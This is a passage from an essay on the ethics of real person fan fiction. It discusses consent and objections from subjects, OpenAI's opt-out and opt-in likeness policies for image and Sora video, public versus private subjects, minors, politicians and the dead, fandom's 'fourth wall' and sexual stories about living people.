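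Minecraft fans also found a practical problem with requiring permission, which is that asking draws celebrities' attention to the stories. One Tumblr user argued that the need for explicit permission forces the creators being written about into fan spaces they might otherwise ignore. When Fanlore's editors counted, AO3 had 10,828 stories about Dream and GeorgeNotFound. If each author had asked, the two men would have had a great many requests to read. A permission rule is meant to protect a celebrity's privacy, but one who would rather never think about these stories is better off if nobody asks.

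### When someone says no

A weaker rule avoids this problem by letting writers depict people who have said nothing, while counting a clear objection against any further stories. Writers don't have to ask permission, and a subject who minds only has to say so once. Many fans accept something like this. A guide for newcomers to Minecraft Tumblr says that most people there will stop doing something if a creator asks, and don't need other fans to ask on the creator's behalf.

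The rule cannot give every objection the same weight, or politicians would use it to escape satire. A writer still has reason to mock a senator's voting record even if the senator is annoyed. But if two hockey players object to a romance about them, the writer can choose two others or invent them. Her story may be less appealing, but no public criticism is lost. So objections should count most against stories about a subject's private life and least against comment on what he does in public. In a story about two people, an objection from either should be enough, since the writer can't leave that person out.

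An objection is also easier to follow if the subject says what he is objecting to. In the 1990s J. Michael Straczynski, who created the television series Babylon 5 and took part in its online newsgroups, asked fans not to post fan fiction there until the show was off the air. His request was about fiction based on his show, not about him, but unlike Williams's post it named a place and an end date, so anyone could tell whether they were following it.

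Some fans ignore even clear requests. The YouTubers Jacksepticeye and Markiplier have said publicly that romantic and erotic material about them makes them uncomfortable, and have asked fans many times to stop. Anglada-Pujol read six popular stories about them as a couple and six about El Rubius and Mangel, all from AO3 and Wattpad. The stories about El Rubius and Mangel roughly match what the two men have said publicly. The stories about Jacksepticeye and Markiplier leave out their discomfort and show both men happily reading the fan material. In one story, they look at fan art of themselves together.

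In one story about El Rubius and Mangel, Mangel is annoyed by the drawings and stories that fans send. The narrator later realises that he may have been annoyed because the fans had guessed the truth. This is an ordinary plot in a romance, where a character denies his feelings until he can't any more. Readers who apply it to the real man will dismiss any objection he makes, as Larries dismissed denials by Styles and Tomlinson.

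Twelve stories can't show how common such disregard is. Anglada-Pujol chose works with at least 10,000 reads in which fans appear as characters, so her sample would miss writers who stopped when Markiplier asked. But it does show that repeated public requests did not prevent popular stories from portraying the two men as grateful for the stories.

Archives offer little help to a subject who objects. Someone who wants a story removed from AO3 can report it, but has to show that it breaks a rule, and no rule requires the subject's consent. A story that stays within the archive's limits on harassment and private information remains up unless its author deletes it. An archive has a good reason for this policy, since a right of removal for singers would also let politicians and others who can hire lawyers take stories down. The policy leaves individual writers to decide whether to respect an objection.

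### Opt-out and opt-in at OpenAI

OpenAI has used a version of each rule. When it added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o in March 2025, it created an opt-out list for people who did not want to be depicted. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company wanted one policy for everyone regardless of status. It did not want to be "the arbiters" of who was important enough to count as a public figure, so it let anyone the model could depict decide for themselves.

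Her wider argument was that broad restrictions always feel safest, but that staff at an AI company see only the harms they can imagine and miss the jokes and ideas that people never produce because the model refuses.

The opt-out list has two advantages over smp-boundaries. People can speak for themselves, so the company does not need to rely on a clip that a fan saved in 2019. The model also enforces the list by refusing, so enforcement does not depend on users harassing one another.

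Under OpenAI's opt-out list, silence counts as permission, yet people can only opt out if they know that the model can depict them and that the list exists. A celebrity's agent will know this, but a private individual may not, and one reader of Jang's post asked how opt-outs would work for "normal" figures. Jang also doesn't describe a way to refuse romantic pictures while allowing political cartoons. An objection made anywhere else may have no effect. Williams told fans on Threads to stop, but posting there does not put anyone on OpenAI's list.

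Video led to a stricter rule. In autumn 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic video with sound, and promoted it partly as a way for friends to cast one another in scenes. Unauthorised videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of Breaking Bad, soon appeared, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Two large talent agencies, United Talent Agency and Creative Artists Agency, also protested.

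In October OpenAI, the union and the agencies issued a joint statement. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* quotes its promise of "strengthened guardrails around replication of voice and likeness when individuals do not opt-in". MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* describes a policy under which all artists, performers and other individuals would have the right to decide whether and how Sora could simulate them. OpenAI said it had required opt-in for living people's voices and likenesses from the start and that the videos of Cranston had got past its filters. If so, the dispute changed the company's enforcement more than its rule. OpenAI dealt with likenesses of the dead separately.

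The union's president, Sean Astin, called opt-in "the only way to do business". Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, gave the more practical reason that rights holders can't feasibly find every use of their material. Actors can't feasibly find every use of their faces either. They would have to keep searching new videos, and by the time they found one to object to, other people would have seen it.

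YouTube's approach, which it was then extending to all creators in its Partner Program, means creators have to search less. Its software looks for synthetic video of a creator's face. The creator can ask for removal, and YouTube reviews each request before deciding. To take part, creators must submit a government ID and a video selfie. The system did not detect imitated voices.

Under an opt-in rule, silence counts as refusal, but it can still be unclear which uses a person has agreed to. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of an actor who records her voice for audiobooks. The resulting voice model could imitate her endorsing a politician or reading out hate speech, and she could not have foreseen every such use when she agreed. They call this the scope problem. Dream faced a minor version of it when fans stretched the meaning of the word "friends".

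They also argue that consent is hard to withdraw, because a trained model keeps traces of a person's data. This is a serious problem for training, but less so for depiction. A company can block new videos of an actor on the day she changes her mind without retraining the model, although it can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

A text assistant has no registration step like Sora's, and the person being written about doesn't see the conversation. Its training data may include an objection, but that information goes out of date, as the fans' blog did. A model trained only on Eret's first statement would keep refusing stories that no longer bothered Eret. If a user says that a streamer has given permission, the model often can't check, and the untrue claim about Dream got more than 16,000 notes on Tumblr. An assistant with web search could look for a recent statement before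 writing a romance about a named person. For Williams, it would find four words on Threads and still have to judge whether he meant fiction.

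## Public figures, private people, minors and the dead

Most people who appear in RPF have never said whether they mind, so fans usually judge a story by who its subject is. They most readily accept stories about performers with a public persona. They tend to leave out spouses, children and other private relatives, or give them small roles. Several large sites forbid sexual content about minors, and hardly anyone defends writing about a private acquaintance. Fanlore records a stricter view among some fans that only big stars should appear in stories, because only they can afford to have a persona carefully shaped for them.

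Fans have several reasons for this ranking, and these can conflict. One is that a performer has a persona to write about, while a singer's husband who has never given an interview does not. A writer who wants him in a story must invent a persona for him or look for facts about his life.

Power also matters, because a film star who dislikes a story can object to it in a newspaper and a classmate can't. But a public platform protects people less than one might expect, as Louis Tomlinson and Harry Styles found with the Larries, fans who believed the two were secretly a couple.

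Fans also worry about who might come across the story. A romance about a pop star is one of thousands, and nearly all its readers are strangers to her, but a story about a named schoolteacher could be among the first results when a parent searches for her. Jess O'Reilly, a sex psychologist interviewed for i-D's *is fan fiction ethical?*, asks writers to imagine the subject's parents, partner and children reading their work. Celebrities have families too, so this is also a reason against some stories that would otherwise seem acceptable because the subject has a public persona and a good publicist.

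### Relatives and acquaintances

Critics of RPF have long considered harm to a star's family worse than harm to the star. Their reason, according to Busse's 2005 essay (excerpted on Fanlore), is that relatives "may not have chosen the spotlight".

A rule such as Tallific's "No Wives" keeps a wife's name out of a story, but it does little else for her if the story is about her husband's affair with his bandmate, because she has to be absent, deceived or unloved for the plot to work. Tomlinson said in 2017 that the Larry pairing felt "a little bit disrespectful to Eleanor", his girlfriend. According to i-D, he also said that it had made him and Styles more distant, because people were looking into everything they did. He was talking about a rumour that many people believed, and nobody can say how much the fiction added to it.

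Fans disagree about which relatives are private. The parents of One Direction's members appeared in the band's films and on the TV talent show The X Factor. In an outtake that Balser describes, Greg Davies of Taskmaster joked that Alex Horne's "pesky wife" had got in the way of the two men's week by the sea. A fan might conclude that Horne's wife is now part of the act, although Davies brought her into it.

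Outside fandom, a spouse can be the main character. In 2016, the radio station WFDD reported, The New York Times Book Review published a story by the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie about Melania Trump, whose husband was then the presumptive Republican nominee. Unlike most drummers' wives, a presidential candidate's wife has a public role in her husband's work.

Almost nobody makes a similar case for putting a colleague or a former girlfriend into a story under her own name. She has no persona or public platform, and the people around her may well read it. AO3 would still host the story, but it bans publishing private information, such as the legal name of someone known only by a pseudonym.

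### Minors

Since 15 April 2024 Wattpad has prohibited any depiction of sexual acts involving someone under 18, whether real or invented. The announcement, *Upgrading our moderation capabilities*, still allows teenage characters to kiss and hold hands, so a fifteen-year-old can write an innocent romance about a singer her own age. Fandom's *Child safety policy*, which applies to the fan wikis the company hosts, bans sexual or suggestive content involving minors.

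AO3 is the main exception. It allows written stories with underage sexual content, even about real people, if the author rates them and adds the required warning. But it prohibits sexually explicit photorealistic images of children, and it does not allow any photorealistic image of a person, including one made by AI, to illustrate a story with underage sexual content. The archive's enforcement committee says it allows the stories because such fiction is legal in the United States and the archive does not make moral judgements about works.

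That explains why an archive might host such a story, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to write one. Adults create much of a child star's persona, and the child is poorly placed to object to what strangers do with it. The story may still be online when classmates or employers look up the child's name. AO3's policy is also a poor precedent for a company whose model writes the text, because AO3 only hosts what others write.

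The rule becomes harder to apply when a subject grows up. Suppose Ines Marlow, the hypothetical singer, had her first hit at fifteen and is now twenty-four. A sexual story set in the year of that hit depicts a minor, whenever someone writes it. A less obvious case is a sexual story that a fan wrote when Marlow was fifteen but that gave her age as twenty-five. Sites should reject this story too, rather than check only the character's age, because changing a number in the text does not change which real child readers are picturing. The safer rule is that the character must be an adult in the story and the subject must be an adult when the author writes it.

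### Politicians

The case for writing about politicians without their permission is unusually strong because they have professionally made personas and more power than other subjects. According to WFDD, AO3 hosted almost a thousand stories featuring politicians in 2016, out of more than two million works. Fansplaining describes a Presidents' Day writing event called "Third Monday" and a popular pairing of Barack Obama with Rahm Emanuel, his first chief of staff. In the Trump era, some writers used RPF to control fictional versions of politicians they disliked.

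*Fanon Bernie Sanders* (Winter, 2020) examined the 82 AO3 stories that carried the senator's name as a tag in August 2018. Thirteen did not feature him, and 32 only mentioned him in passing. Writers borrowed his untidy hair, worn suits and healthcare policy from press coverage, but his policies rarely affected the plot. Six stories paired him sexually with Donald Trump. Winter interprets Trump's submissive role as criticism of his masculinity and ability to lead. In three others, Sanders and Hillary Clinton are a couple, and he supports her emotionally because her husband treats her badly.

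Winter argues that such stories let people who often feel unwelcome in politics take part in it. That may be so, but only some of the stories are political comment. Readers learn little from the romances between Sanders and Clinton about how either candidate would govern, and these stories pair Sanders with someone other than his wife, Jane. The Trump stories do attack a powerful man, but by treating sexual submission as humiliating. Cummings finds that assumption more typical of political RPF than of fan fiction about celebrities.

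Political fiction can also flatter its subjects. In two novels by Andrew Shaffer, Obama and Joe Biden solve crimes together, and in a third Sanders is the detective. Spychala (2024) argues in *Nostalgia, Masculinity, and Real Person Fiction* that the books depend partly on liberal nostalgia for the Obama presidency. Alison Rowley, whose research Cummings summarises, studied self-published Kindle stories about Trump and Vladimir Putin. Some mocked Trump as feminine, while others celebrated him as violently masculine.

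A person can be politically prominent without holding power. Cummings also mentions sadistic Kindle stories about Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games, written to vent anger at her work. Sarkeesian was well known and could answer in public, but she held no office, and the stories attacked her for speaking. A rule that gave writers extra freedom with anyone politically prominent would have protected those stories. It would be better to ask what power the subject has and whether the story is about how they use it.

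### Small audiences and sudden fame

Streamers and podcasters have personas, but many are less distant from their audience than film stars are and use the same websites as their fans. Fansplaining reports that fans of the politics podcast Pod Save America had to make all their stories private after someone posted links to them in a forum whose members included employees of Crooked Media, which produces the show.

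JanitorAI's ban on influencers and streamers makes sense as a response to that risk, but it fits poorly with the idea that having a persona makes someone an acceptable subject. It also uses occupation as a stand-in for fame, so it covers a YouTuber with tens of millions of followers but may not cover a less famous film actor.

The news can make someone famous who has no public persona. Imagine a nurse who is held hostage by militants for two years and then released. For a month everyone knows her name, and then she goes back to work. A novelist might reasonably write about the negotiations that freed her, since the public has an interest in the decisions governments made during them. A romance between the nurse and one of her guards would be much harder to defend, because it would use the worst event of her life for entertainment, and her colleagues and patients would know it was about her.

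Changing a real person's name helps only if readers can't work out who the person is. In 2024 a woman sued Netflix over Baby Reindeer, a series about a stalker, saying she had inspired one of its characters, although the series did not use her name. A story that shows someone committing a crime they have been accused of can also look like a claim that they are guilty. That may be one reason hockey fans wrote so little about the allegation against Patrick Kane.

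Sudden fame also fades, so ten years later the nurse may be as private as anyone else, even though old articles still make her look like a public figure.

### The dead

Fans are generally more relaxed about the dead. One argument on Fanlore's list from 2005 is that historical RPF is acceptable because everyone involved is dead. Published fiction has also portrayed dead people for centuries. Storytellers invented fantastic adventures for Alexander the Great long after his death, and George's examples of RPF include Shakespeare's history plays and Blonde, Joyce Carol Oates's novel about Marilyn Monroe.

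Cummings notes that an early death can make the public less willing to accept a fictional version of someone's life. She also argues that biopics about white people are more often scrutinised as exploitative, while inaccuracies about people of colour may go unnoticed until a family complains, as happened with Green Book, a film about the pianist Donald Shirley.

In the autumn of 2025, users of OpenAI's video app Sora went well past those limits. Michigan Public (2025) reported that within three weeks of the app's launch they had made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes. His daughter Bernice King objected that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, according to Gutierrez (2025). On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking videos of him.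 OpenAI did so only after the estate asked, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control". CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) reports that the company also let other estates ask for the same treatment. University of Miami Law Review's *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that OpenAI had continued to allow likenesses of dead celebrities. Because living people had to opt in, the dead had less protection. Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X also appeared in videos, and Robin Williams's daughter publicly begged fans to stop sending her fakes of her father, writing "You're not making art" in a post quoted by Biometric Update.

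These videos differ from a historical novel partly because a realistic video can pass for a recording. But a written story in which King robs a shop would be objectionable too. It can no longer hurt King, but it can hurt his children and the people the stereotype insults. A novelist who imagines King's doubts on the night before a march may invent just as much, but does so to try to understand him.

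Giving the family a veto is reasonable for realistic video of someone whose children are alive, but it would be a bad rule for written fiction because it would let heirs decide how novelists may imagine the civil rights movement. Many dead people also have no estate to complain for them, and people who speak for the dead have interests of their own. Two surviving members of Queen had considerable creative control over Bohemian Rhapsody, the film about their singer, Freddie Mercury. Cummings notes that the film portrays him as responsible for a breakup of the band that never happened.

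### Can a model tell who someone is?

A fan who writes about a hockey player knows which person they mean, but an AI model can identify the person only from the name and whatever else the user says. If someone asks for a story about Chris Evans, they may mean the American actor, the English broadcaster or a colleague with the same name.

Unfamiliar names are harder still, because the name may be invented, or it may belong to a private person or to a singer who is famous in Jakarta but barely appears in the model's training data. A model can't refuse every request that contains a name it doesn't recognise, because almost any plausible name for an invented character belongs to somebody. It also can't check the subject's identity, as YouTube can when a creator complains about a video, because the subject of a requested story isn't part of the conversation.

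What the user says about the person is usually more informative than the name. "My manager", the name of a school or a request to make the person recognisable to everyone in the office suggests a real private person, and a model can act on those clues without knowing who the person is. Mentions of a school year or a recent birthday can suggest a minor. Out-of-date training data does little harm when a model judges a celebrity's age, because the model will think the celebrity is younger than they are and err towards caution.

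No rule for the model can stop a user from leaving out the clues, or from asking for a story about invented characters and changing the names afterwards. A web search for an unfamiliar name may show whether the person is famous, but if she isn't, it may also give the model details of her private life just before it writes fiction about her.

### One rule for everyone

These difficulties are a good argument for a single rule, like the one Joanne Jang defended at OpenAI. A single rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether a podcaster with 20,000 listeners is famous.

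A single rule for all real people can be far too strict or far too loose. Episode, a platform for interactive stories, bans celebrities and past or present public figures as characters, so an author there cannot put a president in a satire or Cleopatra in a romance. AO3 is much looser and gives a story about a colleague who isn't famous the same basic permission as one about a pop star.

A distinction between public and private people fits the reasons behind the fans' ranking much better. It lets satirists write about a senator without giving the same freedom to someone with a grudge against a neighbour. Its weakness is that fame is a matter of degree and depends on the audience. A head teacher may be a public figure in her town but unknown outside it.

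Even AO3 has not entirely avoided distinguishing public figures from private people. To enforce the Content Policy's ban on private information, its volunteers must sometimes decide what is already public about someone they have never heard of. That is often easier than deciding whether the person is famous. The two questions are separate, since a senator's medical records can be private and a shop assistant's name can be public.

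## The fourth wall: keeping stories away from their subjects

In theatre, the fourth wall is the imaginary barrier between the actors and the audience. Fans use the term for a barrier between their work and the people it depicts or draws on, such as actors, musicians and scriptwriters. Renay, a fan who learned to keep this barrier in the 1990s, writes in a Strange Horizons essay that she was not supposed to send creators her stories or links to fan art, because "the fanwork isn't for them, it's for us".

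Fan stories have never been kept entirely away from their subjects. Fanlore's *Fourth Wall (glossary term)* notes that by 1968 the makers of Star Trek had written to the fanzine Spockanalia that it was required reading in their offices. Spockanalia published "Visit to a Weird Planet" that year, so people who worked with the actors presumably read one of the first fan stories about those actors.

The rule spares the subject from coming across a love scene between himself and a colleague, and it also protects the fans. In the podcast episode *The Fourth Wall*, hosts Klink and Minkel differ over what fans need protection from. Klink mentions lawsuits, which fans used to fear more than they do now. Minkel's reasons are emotional, since the people she writes about might mock her, and she feels that the work is hers and not theirs. Some fans also fear for their jobs. In *The crumbling of the fourth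 wall*, the journalist Aja Romano describes losing work at a local newspaper because the editor found out about Romano's fan fiction.

These purposes don't always apply together. If a star enjoys the stories, fans don't need to shield him from them, but a teacher who writes them under a pseudonym still has a reason to stay hidden.

### What the tools can stop

The oldest way to keep a story from its subject is to change the subject's name, as the Led Zeppelin writers did. Online, this also keeps the story out of searches for the musician's name. Hockey fans use a weaker version on social media. According to Fanlore's *Hockey RPF and the Fourth Wall*, they leave full names out of their tweets because some players and reporters search for their own names.

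On LiveJournal, writers could make a post friends-only, visible only to accounts they had approved. This came closest to the old habit of lending a story to someone trustworthy. It kept out search engines and strangers, including those who wanted to join the fandom, but it couldn't stop a friend from copying the text.

An archive lock on AO3 hides a story, and the search results that would lead to it, from visitors who aren't logged in. But AO3 has millions of users, and a journalist or a singer looking for stories about themselves can create an account. Readers can also download stories as ebooks, and those copies remain after the author locks or deletes the original. Some readers in hockey fandom listed fan fiction on the book review site Goodreads, which advertised the stories to people outside the fandom. Writers in the fandom objected in 2012 and again in 2014. One of them eventually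 changed the names in a popular romance about the players Sidney Crosby and Alexander Ovechkin and republished it as original fiction.

A lock shows honest outsiders that the writer wants to limit who reads a story. In *Henry Jenkins Transcript* (2024), Jenkins says that researchers presume online material is public if no password protects it, but need permission to study anything behind a friends lock.

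Writers can also leave a story public and ask search engines not to list it. The large search engines generally comply, but other software may not, and the link still works for anyone who has it. Klink, whose job was explaining fans to Hollywood companies, used software that collected Tumblr posts about a show, and it brought in a lot of pornography that Klink had never wanted to see. Password-protected archives were much harder for such software to search.

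When writers use a tag to ask a subject not to read a story, or a note to tell Pete Wentz to press the back button, the subject sees the request only after finding the page. The request may not deter them even then. After Alex Horne mentioned one Taskmaster story with that tag, its author told him in a note that the tag was "probably like catnip to you".

None of these tools stops a fan from telling the subject about a story. At a signing, a fan told James and Oliver Phelps, who played the Weasley twins in the Harry Potter films, about stories that made the two characters lovers, and the actors posed with a sign reading "Twins against twincest". The stories were about the characters, but the actors are brothers too. Only the custom against tagging subjects, or sending or mentioning fanworks to them, addresses this kind of breach, and it works only on people who accept it.

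### Hockey in 2012

The hockey panic began in December 2012, some weeks before any player was involved, when Romano, a journalist and fan, announced an article about hockey fandom for the Daily Dot, an online newspaper. Romano promised that it would not focus on RPF, but fans still objected. One worried about the delicate position of the campaign against homophobia in sport. Another expected male fans to use the stories as proof that women had no real interest in hockey. Writers began to lock their work, and after seeing one AO3 tag shrink from 55 visible stories to 10 overnight, Romano withdrew the article.

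Boston Bruins forward Tyler Seguin tweeted a link to his friend Tyler Brown. The link led to a fan's post of pictures celebrating their friendship, which linked to a guide to slash about them. Romano reported in *When celebrities discover fanfiction… about themselves* that Seguin seemed to mean it in good fun. But he had 200,000 followers, and fans hurried to delete their comments so that nobody could trace their journals.

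Rsadelle, who wrote the post, couldn't stop laughing and refused to lock it. She thought letting new people find the community was worth the risk that players would find it too. Another fan, dexwebster, wanted a wall that was "bank-vault impenetrable" and warned that openness would drive everyone else into hiding, so newcomers would find less.

According to Fanlore, the share of hockey works on AO3 that were open to everyone fell from 72% in February 2015 to 43% in December 2022, while the number of locked works rose from about 2,200 to almost 17,800. Works about pairings of players who joined the league more recently are locked at much higher rates than works about the old favourites, which suggests that writers who were not there in 2012 learned the custom from those who were.

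Most RPF writers never locked their stories. In 2015, more than 99% of works about One Direction were public, even though some fans, known as Larries, insisted that two of the singers were a couple and the singers denied it. One Direction writers had more reason than hockey writers to lock stories for their subjects' sake. But a reporter had made hockey writers afraid for themselves, which seems to better explain why they locked more of their stories.

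### Stories as stunts

Television hosts have broken the fourth wall for laughs. Fansplaining reports that in 2012 the British chat show host Graham Norton had the actor Daniel Radcliffe read fan fiction about himself. British Comedy Guide's *Daniel Radcliffe's Fan Fiction Site* instead describes Norton looking at a site of stories about Radcliffe and making up his own with the comedian Ricky Gervais. According to Nordot, Radcliffe has said that he read a story about himself "aloud on TV", so both may have happened. Out's *Daniel Radcliffe Reads Super Gay 'Harry Potter' Fan Fiction On Live TV* (2012) reported that he read a romantic scene between Harry Potter and Ron Weasley on an American programme the same year. None of these accounts suggests that he was upset or mentions anyone asking the writers.

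An event at the British Film Institute in December 2013 shows the writer's side much more clearly. The journalist Caitlin Moran was interviewing Benedict Cumberbatch and Martin Freeman, the stars of the BBC series Sherlock, in front of fans and reporters. She handed them a passage to read aloud, reportedly assuring them it was innocent. The passage came from "Tea", a story on AO3 in which Sherlock Holmes and John Watson become lovers, and the actors stopped reading just before the sex.

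The story was not RPF, since the lovers were characters, but Moran had given it to two actors who hadn't asked for it, and its author had never meant them to have it. The author, mildredandbobbin, told Romano in *Why fans are outraged at Sherlock and Watson reading sexy fanfic* that what Moran did was unfair to the actors, "extremely hurtful" to her and terrifying for other writers. She deleted her fan art blog for fear that more people would see it. Northumbria University's *Slash fiction, cosplay and Sherlocked* (2015) quotes her thanking Moran for "tainting the one thing sometimes that gets me through the day". Moran apologised profusely, according to an eyewitness account in The Millions.

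Anyone could read "Tea" on AO3. Restricting it to registered users might have put off a journalist in a hurry, but not one willing to open an account. The Pod Save America writers had a similar problem, since whoever exposed their stories to the podcast's staff had already found them.

### Subjects who break the wall themselves

Subjects sometimes seek out stories about themselves. Fathallah mentions a couple of cases in "bandom", the fans' name for emo band fandom, in which musicians commented on such stories. Gabe Saporta of Cobra Starship wrote his own, in which he pairs himself with William Beckett of The Academy Is..., murders Pete Wentz and becomes President of the United States.

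Some fans welcomed this as permission, but the musicologist Ross Hagen, in *Bandom Ate My Face* (2015), found that closeness also caused trouble. Bandom thrived on constant contact with the musicians, yet some fans became uneasy about the musicians' behavior, especially when apparently straight men kissed and groped each other on stage. Hagen argues that the musicians' constant online presence threatened to overwhelm the flexibility that RPF needs. The wall therefore also protects the fiction, since a writer can more easily invent a sensitive, politically thoughtful guitarist if the real one isn't posting every evening.

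The hosts of Taskmaster went further. In September 2019 Horne invited Greg Davies onto his podcast and had the two of them sing an explicit poem about themselves that Horne had found on AO3. Davies called it fascinating because it was "clearly by someone who's deranged". Balser recounts that the poem's author added a note to it saying she came from an older school of RPF and would never have shown it to them. "I am in no way responsible for this," she wrote. Around 2023 Horne read the titles of several stories aloud on the show itself, and many viewers learned for the first time that the genre existed.

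The fourth wall protects writers as well as subjects, and a subject can waive only his own protection. Horne didn't need protection from the poem, since he had gone to some trouble to find it, but his broadcasts insulted its author and gave her an audience she hadn't chosen.

### Why the rule weakened

Fans on mailing lists and LiveJournal could usually guess who would read a post. Rosenberg's *Writing To Cope* describes how fans moved to Tumblr and then, after Tumblr banned explicit material in late 2018, to Twitter. On Twitter, a single post could reach fans, their critics, the general public and the person it depicted. Researchers call this context collapse, meaning that audiences a writer would address differently end up in the same place.

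Rosenberg's main example concerns fictional characters. On 6 October 2020 Bryan Fuller, who made the television series Hannibal, supported an artist by retweeting an explicit drawing of the show's two lead characters having sex. Some fans were disgusted, and one said she would never respond to pornographic art of her own employees, which suggests she was thinking of the actors. The argument soon became a fight over what fans should be allowed to draw, and people called for Fuller's death. The artist had no way to post only to sympathetic fans, and one retweet sent the drawing to hundreds of thousands of people.

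Some fans concluded that fandom should abandon the fourth wall. Romano argued in 2013 that the wall protected nobody, since outsiders could already see everything, and that hiding made fans look ashamed. In a Tumblr essay excerpted in Fanlore's *Fandom And The Fourth Wall*, another writer accused fandom of hypocrisy for offering a safe place to explore sexuality while keeping the results secret. Both writers still defended individual fans' right to remain anonymous.

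Their case is good for fan fiction in general but incomplete for RPF, because it only considers how to protect fans. Even if the stigma disappeared and no writer lost a job, a hockey player might still prefer not to be sent a story about himself and a teammate.

### If the subject never finds out

The fourth wall also supports an argument that RPF does no harm. A singer who never learns of a story can't be embarrassed by it, and her life is the same as if nobody had written it.

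That depends on the story staying hidden, which the writer can't promise. Defenders can reply that discovery is usually very unlikely, since a film star probably won't find one romance among thousands, and that it is unreasonable to blame a writer for every remote possibility. This argument works for film stars, but it works less well for podcasters with a few hundred devoted fans, and hardly at all for Horne, who has been looking since 2019.

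A story can harm its subject without the subject ever learning of it, because other people read it. Suppose someone writes a story about an affair between two teachers at a real school and shares it with a few parents. One of the teachers may then lose a promotion because the head teacher has started to wonder about her, and never find out why. This kind of harm is much smaller when the story is about a famous singer and the readers are strangers. It isn't always zero, since stories can change how fans see the real person, as they did with Patrick Kane.

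The hardest objection is that someone can be wronged without being harmed. A landlord who watches his tenant through a hole in the wall wrongs her, even if he takes no pictures and she moves out without suspecting. So "she'll never know" is never a complete defence. The reply is that the landlord sees the real woman, while the writer makes everything up. On this view, writing is more like daydreaming, and hardly anyone thinks a singer has a right to forbid daydreams about her.

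A daydream stays private, but a story that a group enjoys together begins to resemble the jokes colleagues make about someone after she leaves the room. Those jokes can wrong her even if she never hears them, partly because she trusts her colleagues. A singer has no such relationship with strangers on AO3, so they owe her less. They probably still owe her something, even if they keep the story secret from her, and how much depends on whether the story is affectionate or degrading.

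Secrecy also doesn't resolve the objections of a subject who has already spoken up, as Markiplier did. A writer who continues behind an archive lock is considerate in sparing him the sight of the stories, but he asked for more than that. A subject who doesn't know about the stories has no chance to object. Many celebrities would be glad not to know, but a writer who relies on the fourth wall is making that choice for them.

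### Making, publishing and delivering

Fans seldom needed to distinguish between writing a story and sharing it, because most of them wrote in order to share. A person using an AI assistant may make a story without sharing it, so it helps to distinguish between making a story, publishing it and delivering it to its subject. A user makes a story when she asks an assistant for a romance about two singers and reads it alone. She publishes it if she puts it where strangers can find it. Someone delivers it by showing it to one of the singers, whether by messaging him privately, tagging his account or handing it to him on a stage. Different people can do each of these, as when Moran delivered "Tea" without having written or posted it.

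A story that stays in a private chat is better hidden from its subject than a locked work on AO3, which millions of people can open. The fourth-wall norm therefore gives an AI company little reason to refuse to write the story, though there may be other reasons, such as the subject being a child. The norm does give the company a reason to keep the chat private, which protects both the subject and a user who would be mortified if her employer read the story.

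A model has the most control over whether a story is written, because it can decline to write it. It usually has no information about publication unless the user mentions it. Sometimes the form of a request shows that the user means the story to reach its subject, such as a request for an erotic scene written as a message to a singer or as a caption that tags his account. A model can refuse that request and still write an ordinary story about the same man. If it can also send email or post to social media for the user, it would be delivering the story itself, so it should check who the recipient is before sending anything.

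Publication depends more on the product than on the model. The company decides whether chats are private by default, whether search engines can list a shared conversation, and whether its public feed accepts stories that name real people. It can set a stricter standard for the feed than for private chats, just as a fan might write things she would never post. A product can also create and publish content in one step, as Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, does when it answers a request with a public image. If the subject's account is tagged in the thread, Grok also delivers the image to the subject.

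After a user copies the text elsewhere, only the platform where it is posted can do much. That platform can remove a tag, let the subject block the sender or treat repeated messages as harassment. AO3 similarly penalizes writers for deliberately posting stories of harm for the subject to see, but not for the fiction itself.

An assistant can't control what happens to a written story about a real person, but refusing to write any such stories seems excessive. A person who wants to upset a singer can type a cruel message without help, and a refusal would mostly affect people who were never going to send him anything.

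A ban on every kind of delivery would also go too far. A voter who writes a satirical story about her senator's voting record is entitled to send it to him and try to get him to read it. Some subjects will also want to read stories about themselves. If Horne asked an assistant for a scene between himself and Davies, the chance that Horne might see it would hardly be a reason to refuse, though Davies might not want him to sing it on the podcast.

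## Sexual stories about living people

Fans and AI companies disagree most about written sex scenes. AO3 accepts explicit fiction about living people, while AI companies are usually much stricter.

### The defence

The defence of these stories applies only to those about adults. It starts from the fact that people commonly fantasise about celebrities. Fansplaining mentions the "free pass", an agreement between partners that each may sleep with one chosen celebrity if they ever meet. The sex psychologist Jess O'Reilly told i-D that she sees no ethical problem with fantasies people keep to themselves.

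The philosophy paper *The Ethics of Sexual Fantasy* (2009) explains why such fantasies may be more innocent than they look. A belief is wrong if it doesn't match the world, and a desire is unmet until the world changes to match it. A fantasy doesn't have to match the world in either way, so a woman who imagines an affair with a married actor need not want one or believe that he would agree. If this is right, a sex scene is poor evidence of what its author wants from the real person it depicts. But a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, points out that imagining some things can be morally troubling even if people should be free to do it.

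Writing the fantasy down raises a further problem, which the philosopher Carl Öhman posed for pornographic deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI. If people may imagine someone in a sex scene, he asked, why is it wrong to make a video that nobody else will see? Philosophical Disquisitions' *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020) examines his answer, that the videos belong to a practice that degrades women as a group, even when a particular video harms nobody. He thought crude drawings of women someone has met would be wrong if they played the same part in society, but he knew of no common practice of using drawings that way.

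By that test, most slash about singers and actors does fairly well, since women write much of it about men and for one another. The Kindle stories that punish Anita Sarkeesian for her feminism do badly. However, Philosophical Disquisitions objects that much of what is wrong with deepfakes is how easily people can share them and use them to humiliate someone. Text is just as easy to share. The weakest part of the defence is therefore the claim that sharing adds little to a private fantasy, which holds only while the readers are willing strangers who know the conventions.

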